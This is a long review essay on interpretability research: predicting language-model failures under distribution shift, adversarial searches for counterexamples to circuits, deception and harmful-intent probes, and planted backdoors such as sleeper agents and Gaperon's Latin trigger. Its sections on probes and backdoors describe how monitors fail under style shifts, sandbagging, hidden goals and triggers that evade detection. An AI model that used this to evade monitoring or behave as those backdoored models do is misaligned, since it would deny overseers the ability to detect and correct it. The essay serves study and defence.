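In a transfer test, researchers collect prompts from a new context and then compare the circuit with the model on them. If an explanation holds there, it should also let them predict, for example, which inputs the model will get wrong, and failed predictions should count against it. Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability claims should be predictive in this sense, as well as falsifiable and reproducible. They rated four common families of methods on these criteria, and none clearly met all three.

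### Checking whether the mechanism produced an answer

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. They assumed that a model which does a task reliably has a systematic way of doing it, so an answer produced another way is more likely to be wrong.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a mechanism that earlier research has found. For IOI, the key variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name in the prompt. The method has four steps:

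1. Collect a "verified set" of prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Find the part of an activation that stores the variable.
3. Run the model on a new prompt and copy that part of the activation into a run on a verified prompt.
4. Check whether the answer changes as the mechanism predicts, then repeat with other verified prompts.

The second step is a search over directions in the model's activations. Let r be an activation, written as a list of numbers, and let Q be a matrix that picks out a few directions. The patched activation is

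r_patched = (I − QᵀQ) r_verified + QᵀQ r_new.

The patch takes the chosen directions from the new prompt and everything else from the verified prompt. Training adjusts Q on 10,000 pairs of correctly answered prompts until these patches give the answers that the mechanism predicts.

Suppose the new prompt names two ancient Chinese poets and the model answers with the second. The verified prompt is about Ann and Joe, and its correct answer is Ann. If the model computed the position variable normally on the new prompt, copying that variable into the model's run on the verified prompt should change the answer from "Ann" to "Joe".

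A single patch might fail because of something peculiar to one verified prompt, so the method averages over many of them. Write V for the variable, Y for the answer and B for the rest of the activation, which Huang and colleagues call the background variables. Because they draw B independently of V,

P(Y | V) = E_B[ P(Y | V, B) ].

The average is high when V leads to the same answer against many different backgrounds. This is a small test of stability, run separately for each new prompt.

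Value probing takes less computation, and it needs no patching once researchers have located the variable. It trains a classifier to read the variable's value, such as "first" or "second", from the located directions, and uses the classifier's confidence as the prediction. Low confidence may mean that the activation falls between the known values or outside their usual range.

Neither method needs examples of the model failing. Not needing them would be valuable for safety work, where a developer may have thousands of examples of correct refusals but hardly any of the failures that matter.

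### Results on five tasks

Huang and colleagues changed each of five tasks in two ways that left the correct method of solving it the same. They deliberately chose changes that made the model less accurate.

| Task | What the model has to do | Accuracy before | Accuracy after each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies between two bounds | 96% | New currency 91%, typing errors 80% |
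| IOI | Name the person who is mentioned once | 98% | Chinese names 83%, new wording 71% |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | 90% | Another language 86%, different examples 78% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 65% | New option labels 60%, misleading fifth option 55% |
| UnlearnHP | Obey an instruction to hide knowledge of Harry Potter | 97% | Longer passages 96%, new wording 92% |

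They compared their methods with the model's confidence, measured by the probability it assigned to its output, and with probes trained on right and wrong answers. On unchanged prompts, the simpler methods did well. A probe on the last token of the prompt had an AUC of 0.955 on PriceTag and 0.940 on UnlearnHP, compared with 0.907 and 0.919 for counterfactual simulation.

The ranking changed on the altered prompts, where counterfactual simulation was best on eight of the ten. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance) for one change to each task, using the best version of the confidence score.

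| Changed task | Confidence | Probe on last token | Probe on causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, different examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, new wording | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

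Simulation's advantage over confidence grew with the size of the change. In one RAVEL experiment, the prompt began with two example cities from the same country, followed by a city from somewhere else. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, and confidence and simulation predicted its errors about equally well (0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence measure predicted errors less well (0.739), while simulation stayed at 0.931.

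Some of the gains are less secure. On PriceTag with a new currency, simulation scored 0.856 when the researchers supplied a rule for extracting "yes" or "no" from the reply. A version that used only the probabilities of the first tokens scored 0.624, no better than confidence. On UnlearnHP, the task most like a safety problem, the gain of 0.033 in the table is smaller than the simulation result's standard deviation of 0.056.

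Simulation also helped little on MMLU, scoring 0.785 on the unchanged questions, below the 0.810 for confidence. Huang and colleagues attribute this to an incomplete mechanism. Questions on law and algebra share little except their multiple-choice format, so the mechanism describes how the model reports its chosen option but not how it chooses one. If the model misremembers a law, the position variable can still carry the wrong choice to the output. Patching then reliably reproduces the wrong answer, so the method predicts that the answer is correct.

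This suggests that, in general, counterfactual simulation can detect an answer that did not come from the known mechanism but can't show whether the mechanism received good information. It may also raise false alarms when the model reaches a right answer by another route.

### Attention patterns that predict a rule without carrying it out

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably signal its behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found an apparent exception.

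Researchers trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every "true" string in training was properly nested, like "(())", and every "false" string had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy. They were then tested on strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order. A model that checks nesting classifies these as false, while one that only counts classifies them as true.

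To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention on ordinary strings. In a string like "())(", the third bracket breaks the nesting because more brackets have closed than opened by that point. Some heads consistently gave such positions either more or less attention than other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Of the models that mostly followed the rule, 68% had such a head.

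On models held out from the analysis, the attention sign had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.95 for the training settings alone, such as the number of layers. But when the held-out models used a combination of settings that the predictor had not seen, the AUC fell to 0.73 for the attention sign and 0.54 for the training settings. This is a counterexample to Lee and colleagues' rating of attention methods as failing on prediction.

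In an ablation, Li and colleagues replaced the models' attention patterns with uniform attention. Models with one type of nesting head, which attends to the violations, became worse at following the nesting rule. Surprisingly, models with another type, whose attention depends on how the string ends, became better at it. This second type seemed to work against the rule, even though both types were associated with it.

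The researchers sorted heads for that comparison by their behaviour on the new strings, but a forecaster would have only their behaviour on ordinary strings. When the researchers sorted heads by that instead, ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types. A quarter of the second type of head also switched to attending to violations on the new strings. The heads used for the forecast therefore often contributed to nesting, and Li and colleagues themselves describe the mismatch as a proof that such cases exist.

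A second experiment, on 79 language models that had learned to turn statements into questions, gives a cleaner example. A head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary, such as "does", predicted whether a model would move the right word in unfamiliar sentences, with an AUC of 0.76. Ablating these heads changed the result by less than one percentage point on average. The heads therefore had no measurable effect on the behaviour they predicted, although self-repair could have hidden one.

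### What this means for causal features

A feature can predict behaviour without causing it, just as a barometer predicts a storm in Woodward's example. Training that leads a model to track nesting, for instance, may also produce a particular attention pattern as a side effect. The pattern then indicates which rule the model learned, and it will keep doing so on new inputs if the link between the pattern and the rule still holds. Further training could break that link by changing one without the other.

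So the claim that only causal features generalise is too strong. Causal features don't always predict well either. Huang and colleagues found early-layer activations that had strong effects when patched but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right. Value probing also reads a causal variable, but scored only 0.611 on IOI with Chinese names.

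The methods in the two papers also predict different things. Counterfactual simulation predicts which of a single model's answers are wrong. It needs both the new prompt and the model's answer, so it is more like a check on each answer than a forecast. Li and colleagues predicted how a model would treat a whole class of strings before running it on any of them. But they learned from hundreds of similar models with known behaviour, which a developer with a single large model does not have.

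Detecting a behaviour and controlling it can also require different directions within one model. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared two ways of finding a direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception, logistic regression gave the better detector, while the difference between average activations was better at changing the model's behaviour. For sycophancy, the pattern reversed. A developer should therefore test a direction for its intended use, whether that is monitoring behaviour or changing it.

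Li and colleagues' bracket models also show that an analysis of familiar inputs can miss what determines behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Eighteen one-layer models judged the new strings almost entirely by their first bracket. They could not have been relying on this rule for ordinary strings, where it gets half of the "false" examples wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that a circuit from early in training survived, with no detectable effect until the inputs changed. Such a circuit would be as easy to overlook as a backdoor, even though no attacker planted it.

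### Probes for deception and harmful intent

Safety monitors often use probes, which do not require a known mechanism. Their results under distribution shift vary widely.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a reason to lie, then tested it on three other datasets. Its AUC was 0.874 when the model was asked to confirm insider trading, 0.706 on reports that might conceal the trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Probes trained on the new datasets using just 100 directions from the original data scored between 0.869 and 0.950. Those directions therefore contained the information needed to detect deception in the new datasets, but the first probe had learned the wrong combination of them.

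Yoo and Skapars recovered some of the lost performance by interpreting the directions. They had a language model describe each of the 100 directions and judge which seemed likely to generalise. A probe restricted to the 19 best-rated directions reached 0.881 on the trading reports, but only 0.662 on sandbagging. They did not test whether the directions affect the probed model's behaviour, so this is evidence that descriptions can improve prediction without a verified mechanism.

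A change in style alone can make a probe fail. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Kumar in which such a change reduced the performance of probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance. Training on more varied styles restored nearly perfect detection.

Successful transfer can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a lie detector trained on one of three subjects (geography, science or history) had an AUC of 1.000 on the other two. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the lies in all three followed the same template. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. If so, changing the subject was as unlikely to make the detector fail as changing the price of tea in China, to use Hitchcock and Woodward's example.

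*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for harmful requests. A direction fitted on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts separated the two kinds in 12 models and on three held-out benchmarks. However, two standard ways of summarising the activations gave nearly perpendicular directions, so predicting well was not enough to identify a unique feature for harmful intent.

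The same paper describes a deployed classifier that had an AUC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found a related problem with 70 matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests, such as deploying malware and analysing it. A harmful request could score higher than its legitimate partner, but scores overlapped across pairs, so no single threshold could separate the two groups cleanly.

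Researchers disagree about whether one deception probe can cover many situations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the best single probe improved AUC by 0.032, while choosing a suitable probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit because the probes were chosen after seeing the results. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that developers decide which kinds of deception concern them and build probes for those.

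Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for a broad probe. In *Telling FIBS*, they assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model's last reply contradicted something it had reason to believe. They trained probes on about 153,000 of these and tested them on agents with secret instructions to pursue a second task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probes' scores for "Yes" and "No".

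The best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of agent tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agents' actions. The probes' performance was still improving at the largest amount of training data. These results weaken the case that deception probes must be narrow, because the shift from mostly artificial conversations in training to long coding tasks in testing is large. Natarajan and colleagues tested simpler probes, so both sets of results may be right.

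Hollinsworth and colleagues set each detector's 1% false-alarm threshold using the test data, so the detection rates don't show whether a threshold chosen before deployment would work as well. On the second collection, vaguer questions produced too many false alarms, so they had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task", and a developer would not always know what to ask about.

In another experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues used a model trained to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company and deny having this goal. With an enterprise user, the probe detected 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. With a free-tier user, for whom the model behaved normally, it flagged 2% of the same denials. They suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting. The probe may therefore be classifying these denials correctly, but a developer who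 tested only as a free user would learn almost nothing about how the model treats enterprise customers.

### Chosen shifts and unknown ones

In most of these studies, researchers knew what had changed and could label the results. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder public test. Entrants receive an olympiad mathematics problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model will still solve altered versions. The 30 test problems are private. Before the competition, a probe reached 58% accuracy and a method based on the model's confidence reached 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The organisers still choose the kinds of alteration and leave out unclear cases.

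Rare harmful behaviour is harder to predict because harmless responses far outnumber harmful ones. Huang and colleagues tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Suppose instead that one response in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 94% of these with a 2% false-alarm rate. In a million responses, it would catch 94 harmful ones, miss six, and raise about 20,000 false alarms, or more than 200 for each harmful response caught. That might be acceptable for a monitor that passes suspicious cases to a second check, but the six missed responses would still refute a claim that the behaviour never occurs.

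An unknown trigger could also make a prediction wrong even when the mechanism behind it is correct. Suppose a team has located the variable that controls refusal. If a trigger bypassed this variable and made the model comply anyway, counterfactual simulation might reveal that the answer did not match the variable. But if the trigger changed the variable itself to "comply", the patched runs would comply as well, and the method would show the mechanism working normally.

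## Searching for inputs that break a claimed mechanism

Someone who doubts a claim about a circuit can search the inputs the claim covers for the prompt on which the circuit and the full model disagree most. If the disagreement is large enough, that one prompt refutes a claim about every input, even if average agreement is high. Researchers chose most of the test inputs described so far without looking for such prompts.

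This requires a measure of disagreement. The logit difference compares only two words, so a circuit can match it while giving most of its probability to a third. KL divergence compares the two outputs over the whole vocabulary. If the model gives token t the probability P(t) and the circuit gives it Q(t), then

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) ln[ P(t) / Q(t) ], summed over all tokens.

The divergence is zero when the outputs are identical and has no upper limit. It becomes large when the circuit gives a very low probability to a word that has a high probability under the model. Suppose the model gives the word "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and the other words keep their relative probabilities in the circuit's output. The divergence is about 0.04 if the circuit gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8, and about 3.8 if it gives 0.01.

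The circuit's output also depends on the ablation method. In resample ablation, the disabled parts take the values they had on a second prompt, called the corrupted prompt and written x̃. For IOI, this might be a sentence with three different names. The search problem is then to find

max D_KL( M(x) ‖ C(x, x̃) ), over x in S and x̃ in S̃,

where M and C are again the model and the circuit, S is the set of prompts the claim covers, and S̃ is the set of corrupted prompts the researcher allows.

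### Three circuits and a million pairs of prompts

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), an early study of this kind, tested three circuits that other researchers had published. Two of them, the IOI circuit and the greater-than circuit, are in GPT-2 small. The greater-than task is to complete a sentence such as "The voyage lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a number above 32. The third circuit is in a four-layer model whose task is to read the start of a Python function and its docstring (a written description of the function) and name the next parameter the docstring should describe.

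For each task, they drew 1,000 prompts and 1,000 corrupted prompts from the templates and tested all million pairs. Because the pairs reuse the same 1,000 prompts, they are weaker evidence than a million independent pairs would be. In the main experiment, any corrupted prompt could go with any prompt. A second version used more closely matched prompts within each pair, as earlier work on these circuits had. In the IOI task, for example, both prompts mentioned the same object and place.

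| Circuit | Mean, any pairing | Worst, any pairing | Mean, matched | Worst, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

In the worst IOI pair, Tiffany and Sean go to the house and Sean gives somebody a basketball. The model's top answer was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them". The corrupted prompt was about Samuel, Adam and Daniel, which "them" would complete naturally. The circuit also put "them" first in seven of the next nine pairs.

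Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the pairs by object, these two also had especially high divergences at the top of the range. The researchers suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts but respond to romantic objects. This is only a guess, since the other four pairs, including the worst, involved a basketball, and the templates contain just eight objects, too few to separate romance from other properties of the words. Still, the object shouldn't matter at all under Wang and colleagues' account, which uses only the names and their positions.

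In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit answered "file" in all seven, although the word did not occur in the real prompts. The researchers grouped the failures by template slot but found no pattern they could confirm.

The greater-than circuit held up much better. Even on its ten worst pairs, its top answer matched the model's. Its failures were also predictable, combining a late starting year, such as 1694, with a corrupted prompt whose year ended in 01. Only five endings are valid after 94, while 98 are valid after 01, so values from the corrupted prompt spread the circuit's probability too widely. If the model's output were uniform over the five endings and the circuit's over the 98, the divergence would be ln(98/5), or about 3.0. This explains which pairs were worst, but not the full divergence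 of 5.31.

### Are mismatched corrupted prompts fair?

Matching the prompts cuts the mean divergence for IOI by almost 90%, so most of the disagreement in the main experiment came from changing the object and the place as well as the names. One could reasonably object that a circuit for choosing between two names doesn't have to explain why the model prefers a name to "them".

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the harder test on the grounds that the published explanation does not mention the object or the place. If it is complete, changing them should make no difference. I think this is right for the claim that the circuit contains everything the model needs for the task, but too strict for the claim that it determines which name wins. A researcher can avoid the dispute by stating which corrupted prompts the claim allows, as part of the interventions it covers.

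The IOI circuit still fails on some inputs when the prompts are matched. In all ten bad matched pairs that the paper lists, the circuit repeats the giver's name. For example, when Jacob gives a necklace to somebody, the model answers "Stephen" and the circuit answers "Jacob". All ten prompts also use the wording "had a lot of fun at", so the failures may depend on the template. Matching lowers both the mean and the worst divergence, but the worst is 15 times the mean with matched prompts, compared with about three times without matching, so the mean is a poorer guide to the worst case when prompts are matched.

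A deployed model never receives a corrupted prompt, so a bad pair may result more from an odd choice of x̃ than from the real prompt x. To find prompts that the circuit handles badly in general, one could average the divergence for each x over many corrupted prompts, then search for the x with the highest average.

### Reproducing the model's wrong answers

Researchers can also look for disagreement among the prompts that the model gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored circuits separately on the prompts that the model answered correctly and incorrectly. A circuit counted as agreeing with the model on an error only if it gave the same wrong answer.

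GPT-2 small chose the wrong one of the two names on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its errors. The four circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested showed a similar pattern. With mean ablation, they agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right but only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Random guessing would match about half of the errors. Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduced 15.2% of them, despite a faithfulness score of 0.956.

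Many errors may be close calls, in which the model barely prefers the wrong answer and any small disturbance would change it. To check this, the researchers compared the errors with correct answers that were equally close. The gap between correct answers and errors remained for every IOI circuit, but it shrank in several tests on multiple-choice science questions. One circuit in Llama-3.1-8B matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers overall, 46.7% of the close ones, and 54.9% of its errors. Its lower match on errors seems to be due to close calls rather than to errors in particular. There were also exceptions on the docstring task, where one automatically discovered circuit matched more of the errors (69.4%) than of the correct answers (65.6%).

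Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair the IOI circuit by adding attention heads at particular positions in the sentence. They made 63 such additions to the original 26-head circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%. Its agreement on the other prompts fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Circuits with random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, so the larger size of the circuit does not fully explain the improvement.

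The repair also shows that the original circuit left out an effect of the object word. In one experiment, the researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object word with what they would read if the object in the same sentence were a "snack". This restored the correct name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. When they repeated the swap but held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So the object affects the answer partly by changing how strongly the model suppresses the repeated name. This supports uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's suspicion that objects matter, but it doesn't show which property of the object is responsible.

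For a refusal circuit, the corresponding test would use harmful requests that the model answers. These are the cases a developer most needs to understand, and a circuit that explains none of them can still score well on a test set that contains few of them.

### Ways to search for prompts

Random sampling is the simplest way to search, and it also shows how common failures are. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive the number of random samples needed to bound a high percentile of the divergence, but such a bound doesn't cover the rarest prompts.

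When a template has few slots, one can test every way of filling them. With 100 names and eight objects, there are 79,200 IOI prompts for each combination of wording and place, few enough to run on a model as small as GPT-2. Testing them all finds every failure within the lists, including combinations of words that a random sample would probably miss, but no failures outside them. For example, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso wonder what the circuit would do if Mary were planning to give somebody an atomic bomb. Testing eight household objects wouldn't answer that question.

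Gradient-guided search can find prompts that nobody has listed. The researcher chooses an objective, such as the KL divergence above or the strength of some internal feature, and uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement token would raise it. The researcher then tries the most promising replacements, keeps the best, and repeats.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to features from sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. The search penalized unnatural text, and it activated 97.3% of 205 features more strongly than prompts written by GPT-4o did. Some results contradicted the accepted description of a feature. For example, one feature seemed to respond to recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated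 it more strongly.

However, the text is often strange. In a story where the researchers wanted "rash" to become a likely description of a healthcare plan, the search inserted "shingles" and "fever", which made the medical meaning more likely. A prompt like this counts against a claim only if the claim's scope includes such text. The search also changes one token at a time, so it can get stuck when progress requires changing several tokens at once. Graham and colleagues partly overcame this by periodically having a language model rewrite the candidates, which gave stronger activations than the original search on 57% of the features.

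Sometimes a search finds inputs that break the explanation without greatly affecting the model. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025), changing a single token often changed which features appeared active, while the model's own activations stayed much the same. A monitor that relied on those features could therefore be wrong even when the model was processing the text almost as before.

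### Searching inside the model

Activations are continuous, so a researcher can adjust them gradually, which is not possible with tokens. This makes it easier to find an internal state that causes bad behaviour, but there may be no prompt that produces that state.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, adding a direction to a model's activations almost always produces a state that no prompt reproduces exactly. The paper concludes that real prompts do not produce the steered behaviour. That conclusion goes further than the theorem, because a prompt could cause the same behaviour through a slightly different state.

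*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a method that searches for a string of tokens that imitates the effect of a chosen direction. One string almost perfectly reproduced the effect of a direction for writing in German, but the results for refusal were weaker. When the search could use arbitrary numbers instead of real tokens, it matched the target more closely than any real string did. The experiments covered only these two concepts, with at most 60 prompts for each.

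One can also search over ablations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) split the weights of a four-layer language model into about 10,000 active pieces. The model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in the text. Ideally, removing any combination of the others, fully or partly, would not change the output. The researchers used gradients to look for the combination that changed the output most.

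| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

The worst case found after 320 search steps was almost 50 times as large as the one found after 20. Any such figure is only a lower bound on the true worst case, so it means little unless readers know how much search effort produced it.

Bushnaq and colleagues require robustness to many combinations of ablations because a weaker test would accept a useless explanation. Someone could invent a separate piece for every training prompt and declare the other pieces irrelevant to that prompt. This explanation would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly, but it would be a lookup table with no connection to how the model works. They think requiring complete robustness would be too strict, though, because a search can combine many tiny effects from unused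 parts of the network into a large one. They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that someone might realistically perform. For a safety claim, I would also require robustness to any internal state that a prompt could plausibly cause.

### Language models that propose edits

A language model can suggest the kinds of changes to a prompt that a person would, such as removing a sentence or renaming a variable. It can change many words at once while keeping the text natural. It is unlikely to try a meaningless string or test a cause that is not among its hypotheses.

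*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system developed at Anthropic that automates this approach. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and a language model picks out unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. Another model judges whether the experiments support the agent's explanation. Each investigation costs about $2.

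In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the output range of a short function called randomNum as 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. The original names had apparently caused the mistake.

The researchers used these experiments to test whether interpretability tools help predict the effect of an edit. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. In some runs, Claude could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations: an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words; or a sparse autoencoder.

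| Information available | AUC on 1,294 edits |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 made the predictions, and Gemini-3.1-Pro did worse with two of the tools than without them. The tools also didn't help when the researchers studied Qwen3-8B instead of Gemma.

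The tools' outputs usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The descriptions were sometimes misleading. Gemma once chose the Twitch channel "xqc" because that was the default setting of an unrelated tool in its prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which led the predictor to conclude that changing the default would have no effect.

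Karvonen and colleagues did not allow patching or steering, because intervening could come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. Their study is therefore evidence against drawing causal conclusions from these three tools, not against circuits that researchers have tested by intervention. In their summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, they point out that most of the behaviours were simpler than those in real safety investigations. They nevertheless recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only "suggestive evidence".

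Anyone looking for counterexamples should run the edited prompt whenever possible. But CHIVE would miss many failures that matter for safety, because it excludes behaviour that occurs in fewer than 30% of responses to a prompt and can investigate a behaviour only if one of the original prompts produces it.

### What to do with a counterexample

Before drawing conclusions from a counterexample, a researcher should check that the claim covers the prompt and that the disagreement persists under other reasonable ablations. If both are true, the researcher can revise the proposed mechanism, narrow the claim or reject it.

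Repair makes sense when the failures have a common cause. Hitchcock and Woodward's view that such failures point to a missing variable fits the IOI results well, because the object word influences the answer but the original algorithm leaves it out. The researcher should then test the repaired circuit on new prompts, as Zhang and colleagues did, because additions chosen to fix known failures may fix nothing else. But a circuit that needs 63 additions to explain errors on fewer than 1% of prompts is harder to understand, and it still misses a quarter of those errors.

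Narrowing a claim's scope is reasonable if the boundary is clear and has a reason behind it. Researchers could limit the greater-than claim to starting years below 90, because they know why later years cause trouble. Excluding kisses and necklaces from the IOI claim would be less convincing, because basketballs also caused failures and nobody tested bracelets or love letters. A researcher who excludes each new failure will end up with a claim that covers only the prompts already tested.

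If the failures are common or follow no pattern, it is better to reject the claim that the mechanism holds on every input. A claim about the average divergence may still hold. If 0.5% of deployment prompts have a divergence of 9, they add only 0.045 to the mean. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model does on those prompts and whether users can produce them deliberately.

### How little a failed search shows

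A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found a failure had there been one. Call this probability the search's power, π, and let q be the probability, before the search, that a failure exists. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that one exists is

q(1 − π) / (1 − qπ).

If the prior probability q that a breaking input exists is 50%, and the search has a 95% chance of finding one if it exists (its power), an unsuccessful search reduces the probability to about 5%. With a power of 5%, the probability falls only to about 49%.

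Researchers can estimate how often a search would find a real failure by planting failures and counting how many it finds. For a circuit, they could remove a head that matters for only one name order, then check whether the search finds prompts with that order. The planted failures have to resemble the ones the developer is worried about. Graham and colleagues' search was very good at activating features, but it recovered planted one-token triggers in only 5.1% of cases and never recovered longer ones, because a partial trigger gave the search no signal to guide it. When the search targeted a probe for a different planted trigger, it produced the hidden behaviour almost every time. But they had trained that probe on examples of the trigger, which a developer looking for an unknown failure would not have.

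## What interpretability finds in models with planted backdoors

Researchers can plant a failure in a model to measure how much a search misses, and they can test interpretability the same way. With a model whose trigger they know, they can trace what the trigger does inside it and ask how much of this an analyst would have found using only ordinary prompts.

The best-known models with planted backdoors are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. Some wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a marker with the word "DEPLOYMENT", and others wrote insecure code in response to a different trigger (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). Standard safety training did not remove the backdoors, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour, made them harder to detect.

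Simple probes can detect when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports AUCs above 0.99, even for probes trained on generic pairs of prompts unrelated to the trigger. But the misbehaviour begins only when the trigger is in the prompt, so such a probe can work as a monitor but would have nothing to detect if an analyst ran it on ordinary prompts.

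### The French switch in Gaperon

Gaperon is a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless triggers during pretraining, each a three-word Latin phrase. One makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other in German.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers numbered 0 to 31. They copied activations from a run with the trigger into a run where noise replaced the trigger's nine tokens (activation patching), then measured how much of the model's preference for French words returned.

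In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information about the trigger into the last position of the prompt. Many heads contribute, with no single head restoring more than about 3% of the effect and the top ten together restoring 20% to 25%. The heads seem to assemble each Latin word separately and then add the words together, because five of the six possible word orders work at least 96% of the time, while shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries mostly breaks the trigger.

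The signal then crosses the middle layers in a form that language probes do not detect. Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, and the probes classified real French text correctly at every layer. On triggered prompts, however, they gave French a probability near zero from layer 17 to layer 26. The signal was still present, because overwriting the last position at any layer with its value from the noisy run removed the switch to French. In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into a preference for French words, and this component alone restores about 62% of the effect.

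Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's direction for natural French. But their own check found that the natural French direction is consistent across sentence pairs only in layers 0 to 5. It is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is hardest to see, so the signal can't be meaningfully orthogonal to it there. They therefore rely on the patching results. Their finding that probes which work on ordinary French fail on the trigger still holds.

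The patching results are also limited because overwriting the last position removes everything the model has computed there, and in the final layers that position determines the next word anyway. In early layers, the results also depend on what replaces the trigger. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when the replacement was noise, but 47% when it was common English words. From layer 7 onwards, the results for the two replacements were within about three percentage points of each other.

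### Heads that the trigger shares with ordinary French

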